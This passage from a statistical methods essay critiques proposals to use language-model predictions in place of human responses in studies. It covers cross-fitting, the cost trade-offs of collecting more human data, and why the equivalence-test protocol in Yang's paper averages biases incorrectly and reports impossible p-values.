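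Cross-fitting fixes the intervals. The researcher splits the human sample in half, estimates the weight on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. This raises the threshold for 20 ratings to .35. The result also depends slightly on which ratings fall in each half. In the software example by van Loon and Kanopka, three runs of one method on the same data gave effects of 0.170, 0.177 and 0.187.

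### Would the human data have been enough?

Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate a model's bias might be just as happy using those data alone. That depends mostly on the size of the study. At $5 per human answer and one cent per prediction, the gain of 1,275 effective decisions in the moral-dilemma study would be worth about $6,400 and cost about $1,100. The same percentage gain in a study of 200 people is worth about $130, which hardly covers the time needed to do the extra analysis or explain it to reviewers.

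For ratings of texts, where the correlation may be .8 or .9, even a fairly small project can avoid most of its human labelling. The calculation is also different when researchers can't recruit more participants at any price, as with patients who have a rare condition. But a model may predict these people's answers badly, and a small sample makes that harder to detect.

### Substituting the model after an equivalence test

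Haobo Yang goes further in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), proposing that a model's answers could replace people's in many tasks that depend only on average responses, after a calibration study and an equivalence test.

The proposal rests on a proof about prediction error. As the training data grow, the model's expected squared error for the average response in condition $k$ approaches $\epsilon_k^2$, where $\epsilon_k$ is the remaining gap between the model's answer and the human average. If the gap is zero, no method could predict better, but the proof doesn't show that it is zero for any real model. The proof also assumes that the training data are a representative random sample from the target population and include the conditions under study. Yang concedes that real training data are likely to violate the first assumption,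 and rules out new kinds of experiment because of the second, which leaves mostly experiments similar to ones already run with people.

The burden therefore falls on the calibration study. It requires at least 500 pairs of human and model responses, with at least 50 per condition. The researcher estimates the model's bias in each condition, averages these into an overall bias $\hat{b}$, and compares it with the smallest effect of interest, $\Delta$. If $|\hat{b}|$ is at least as large as $\Delta$, the model is unsuitable. Otherwise the required number of model responses per condition is, leaving out a term for prompts that the model misreads,

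$$N_{\text{model}} = \frac{N_{\text{human}} \times v}{(1 - |\hat{b}|/\Delta)^2},$$

where $N_{\text{human}}$ is the number of people an ordinary study would need and $v$ is the variance of the model's responses divided by that of people's.

Averaging the biases is a mistake if the goal is to estimate a difference between conditions. In one worked example, two product descriptions differ by 0.6 points in how much people want to buy the product, and the model's average bias is 0.12. If the bias is 0.12 in both conditions, the difference is unaffected. But biases of 0.42 and −0.18 have the same average, and they would either double the difference or erase it, depending on which description has which bias. The protocol recommends plotting the bias for each condition, so a careful user might notice, but the rule for rejecting a model wouldn't detect the problem.

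The equivalence tests in the worked examples are also impossible. Yang reports that the model passes all of them, with $p < .01$ in the first two. But the stated variances and sample sizes imply standard errors larger than the margins. Even if the human and model effects matched exactly, the p-values could not be smaller than these:

| Example | Margin | Standard error | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
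| Political attitudes | 0.02 | 0.039 | .31 |
| Wish to buy a product | 0.2 | 0.31 | .26 |
| Teaching methods | 0.1 | 0.14 | .24 |

Fixing this would defeat the purpose of the proposal, because the check would take more people than the experiment it is supposed to replace. In the political example, the effect of interest is 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An ordinary experiment needs about 175 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. Passing the equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 would take a comparison group of about 540 people per condition, about three times as many, even for a perfect model with unlimited responses. The 500 calibration responses alone come to 250 per condition, which is also more than the experiment needs.

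A lab could still benefit if one calibration study covered many later experiments. But Yang criticises earlier comparisons of models and people because success on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee success on another. The same objection applies to an equivalence test.

Hullman and colleagues have the stronger position on confirmatory research. In their approach, a researcher with, say, 500 human responses combines them with model predictions. Because the human answers stay in the final estimate, it is valid even if the model is inaccurate, as long as the human sample is suitable.

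Replacing human ratings with a model's is easier to defend for a long list of items than for new experiments. Suppose people rate a random 1,000 words from a list of 40,000, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average error then has a standard error of 0.016, so an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 is feasible. Because the researcher drew the 1,000 words at random, the result applies to the other 39,000. However, the test covers only the average error, and the errors might still be related to word length or frequency. A researcher who wants to use the ratings in a regression can check for this with the same 1,000 words and correct for it if necessary.
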